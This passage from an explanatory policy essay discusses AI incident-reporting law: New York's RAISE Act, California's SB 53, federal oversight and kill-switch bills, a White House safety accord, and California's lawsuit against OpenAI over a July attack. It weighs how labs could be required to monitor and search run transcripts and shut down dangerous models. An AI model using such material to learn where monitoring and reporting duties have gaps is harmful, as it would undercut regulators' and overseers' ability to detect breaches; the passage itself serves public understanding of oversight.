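It is also unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, the staff who saw the message board in May knew more than the leaders who handled the outage in July. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed partly addressed this. It also started the reporting deadline when the developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which would have made it harder to wait for certainty. That version covered critical failures of technical controls too, if they gave demonstrable evidence of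 a higher risk of critical harm. Under that wording, New York would have had a better case for requiring a report about the compromised package server.

Even a reasonable-belief standard does little about a breach that nobody has noticed. To catch those breaches, the law would have to require labs to monitor their runs, keep the transcripts, search them at set intervals and report how many runs they had searched, even if they found nothing. California has taken a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries are due whether or not there has been an incident, but they too rely on assessments the developer writes itself.

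### Courts and Congress

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The New York Times that reporting incidents like OpenAI's "is still voluntary". That is an overstatement, because California's law requires some reports, but it is nearly true for breaches that injure nobody. Subramanyam supports two bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which thezvi criticizes for overriding too much state law. If Congress passed a similar bill, the state reporting duties might be changed or removed.

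For now, the federal approach relies on voluntary commitments. In October, AI companies signed an accord at the White House that includes internal controls and layers of internal and external review. thezvi, in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, considers it real progress. But external review could mean eight weeks with access to confidential information or two days with a fixed list of questions, so the value of that commitment depends on the terms of each review.

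State attorneys general can go further because they can demand documents without the company's consent. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The state can therefore challenge a lab's public account, but only on catastrophic risk and its management.

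California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case could test whether OpenAI should have stopped because of the signals it received in May and June. If the case goes far enough, the state can obtain internal messages and logs through the court and question staff under oath, including about the week after July 13, which OpenAI kept out of the METR investigation. That could take years, during which OpenAI's lawyers will probably want the company to say less in public. The case could also settle before the state obtains most of the evidence.
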